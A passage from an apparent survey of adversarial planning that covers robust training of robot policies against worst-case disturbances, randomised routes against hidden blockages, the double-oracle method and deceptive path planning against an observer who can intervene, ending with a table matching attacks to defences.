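The 2019 training helped two of the four robots under attack. When nobody interfered, it lowered every robot's score, by 85% for HalfCheetah. The different kind of attack can't explain these losses, because they occurred without any attack. Nie and colleagues say such losses are common when a policy trains alongside an attacker. Nie and colleagues may also have tuned a competitor's method less carefully than their own.

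Their method doesn't train a separate attacker. It keeps two estimates of how well the policy will do, one for normal operation and one that assumes the worst permitted disturbance at every future step, and improves a weighted average of the two:

$$\omega\, Q(s, a) + (1 - \omega)\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s, a + \delta^*)$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action in state $s$, $\delta^*$ is the worst disturbance, and $\omega$ sets the weight on normal operation. Values of $\omega$ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. With a similar weighting on the S–A–T map, the agent would go through A only if $\omega$ were above two thirds.

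The method needs extra computation to find $\delta^*$ during training, but it learned about as much as TD3 from the same amount of experience. The strongest attack still cut the robots' scores by 54% to 75%, so the method doesn't make them safe. That attack was tailored to each policy, so it is a tougher test than a fixed set of disturbances.

### The price of being unpredictable

The online attacker in *Adversarial Planning* has to guess the agent's next step, and Vie and colleagues point out that the guess can be wrong if the agent's search is partly random. The optimal plan is easy to predict, but an agent that follows a worse plan already suffers some of the damage the attacker wanted.

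An agent can sometimes make its behaviour less predictable without choosing a worse plan. In the cargo swap, several plans share the lowest cost of 6, so the agent can choose among them at random. But every plan has to load cargo 1 in San Francisco and unload it in New York, so choosing at random can't hide those actions.

When the alternatives differ in cost, the agent must decide how often to use the higher-cost one. Suppose towns A and B lie between S and T, and no road runs directly from S to T. S–A, A–T and S–B cost 1 each, and B–T costs 2. The attacker secretly blocks either A–T or B–T before the agent leaves. The table gives the agent's average cost.

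| Agent's first choice | No attack | A–T blocked | B–T blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Always B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A with probability 1/4, otherwise B | 2.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

When nobody attacks, the best mixture has an average cost 0.75 above that of the lowest-cost route, but it reduces the worst-case average cost from 5 to 3.5. It uses the higher-cost route three times out of four because a blockage at A adds more cost, since the agent then has to fall back on the higher-cost route. An even split would let the attacker raise the average cost to 4.

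The mixture works only because the attacker fixes the blockage in advance. An attacker who waited to see which way the agent went could raise the average to 4.25. The agent would then do better to go through B every time, which guarantees at most 4.

Finding such mixtures is hard on larger problems because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. In *Towards Adversarial Geometric Planning*, Edelkamp, Rytíř and colleagues (2022) noted that the planners of the time couldn't produce randomised plans, and proposed combining them with the double-oracle method. This method starts with a few plans and a few attacks and finds the best mixture of each. For each side, a planner then looks for a better reply to the other side's mixture. The method adds any better replies and repeats the process.

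On the map with two towns, the method could start with the route through A and the attack on A–T. The agent's best reply is to go through B, and the attacker's best reply to that is to block B–T. Once both replies are added, the mixture in the table is optimal and neither side can find a better reply, so the method stops. On real problems it may call the planner many times, and each call requires solving a full planning problem. Edelkamp and colleagues' paper is a research proposal with no test results.

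### Misleading an observer who can intervene

When an attacker has to infer the agent's goal, the agent can also use deceptive path planning, choosing routes that suggest the wrong destination or keep several destinations plausible for as long as possible. Most research assumes that the observer only watches, but *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) considers an observer who can change the map.

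The agent moves on a grid with several possible goals. The observer knows the possible goals but not the real one, and can put an obstacle in one of a few places. The observer expects the agent to travel fairly efficiently, so it uses the agent's position to update how likely each goal is. When it intervenes, it puts the obstacle where it would lengthen the agent's journey most on average, given those likelihoods.

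Suppose there is a goal on the left and one on the right, and the observer can block either side. The journey has a cost of 10 if the observer blocks the side with the real goal and 4 if it blocks the other. An observer who is 70% sure that the real goal is on the right blocks that side and expects a cost of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$. If the real goal is on the left, the agent's cost is only 4.

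The agent can pursue either of two aims. One is to minimise the damage that the observer expects to do:

$$\max_{i} \sum_{G} b(G)\, J_i(G)$$

where $b(G)$ is the observer's belief in goal $G$ and $J_i(G)$ is the cost of reaching $G$ after intervention $i$. In the example, this is lowest, at 7, when the observer thinks both goals equally likely. The other aim is to minimise the damage that the observer's chosen intervention will really do to the journey. In the example, it is enough to make the right-hand goal seem slightly more likely. A separate setting controls how large a detour the agent will accept for the sake of deception.

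Deceiving an observer takes little extra computation. If the observer is passive, it takes one calculation per possible goal, followed by a linear program, which is a standard and fast kind of optimisation. If the observer can intervene, it takes one calculation for each pair of goal and intervention.

The experiments used two grids and compared the new routes with deceptive routes designed for a passive observer and with cautious routes that minimise the worst-case cost. Each agent followed its route until the observer placed an obstacle, then took the shortest remaining route. The results depended heavily on when the observer placed the obstacle. Each grid had a critical window, from step 1 to step 5 on one and from step 19 to step 30 on the other, when small movements changed the observer's beliefs a lot and an obstacle changed the journey a lot.

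Within these windows, the new routes were as short as the cautious ones or shorter. They also did better than the older deceptive routes, except on the second grid after step 26, where the older routes designed to look ambiguous did better. Outside the windows, the older routes did better on the first grid, and the results on the second were mixed. The older methods also made pointless detours to mislead the observer about goals that no obstacle could affect. When the agent accepted very large detours, the new method produced routes similar to the cautious ones.

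These tests provide limited evidence because they used only two small grids, and the observer never suspected deception. An observer who knew the method could discount an obvious feint and might then choose the most harmful obstacle. A cautious route's guarantee still holds against such an observer because the guarantee doesn't depend on what the observer believes.

Deception also fails if the attacker doesn't need to know the goal. In the police chase, a terrorist heading for the train gains nothing by pretending to head for the bus, because both routes pass through the corridor that the patrol wants to block. She would have to convince the police that she is heading for the airport, which lies in another direction, and that takes longer.

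### Which defence fits which attack

The table covers attacks on planners with explicit models, along with the attacks on trained robot policies.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Fitting defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged road closure | control of a report the planner trusts | check it against an independent source | sources that copy one another |
| False goal | access to the goal before planning | confirm it with whoever set it | replanning and surprise monitoring don't detect it |
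| Edits that raise cost or planning time | access to the planner's input | compare both with earlier runs | new tasks, and changes within normal variation |
| Real removals before departure | physical access and time to search | fortify links | protects the wrong links if the defender misjudges the budget |
| Hidden blockage | a good prediction of the route | cautious or randomised route | costs more when nobody attacks |
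| Live removals | sight of the agent and quick access to its next link | worst-case plan or $k$-fault plan | one removal more than the plan allows for |
| Interference at every step | a move each time the agent moves | strong cyclic adversarial plan | no time limit, and no guarantee if the attacker sees the agent's choice first |
| Disturbed robot movements | access to the control signal, or a way to push the robot | training against the worst disturbance | strong attacks still do serious damage |
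| Goal recognition followed by a block | sight of the agent and a list of likely goals | deceptive route | an observer who expects deception, or goals that share a landmark |
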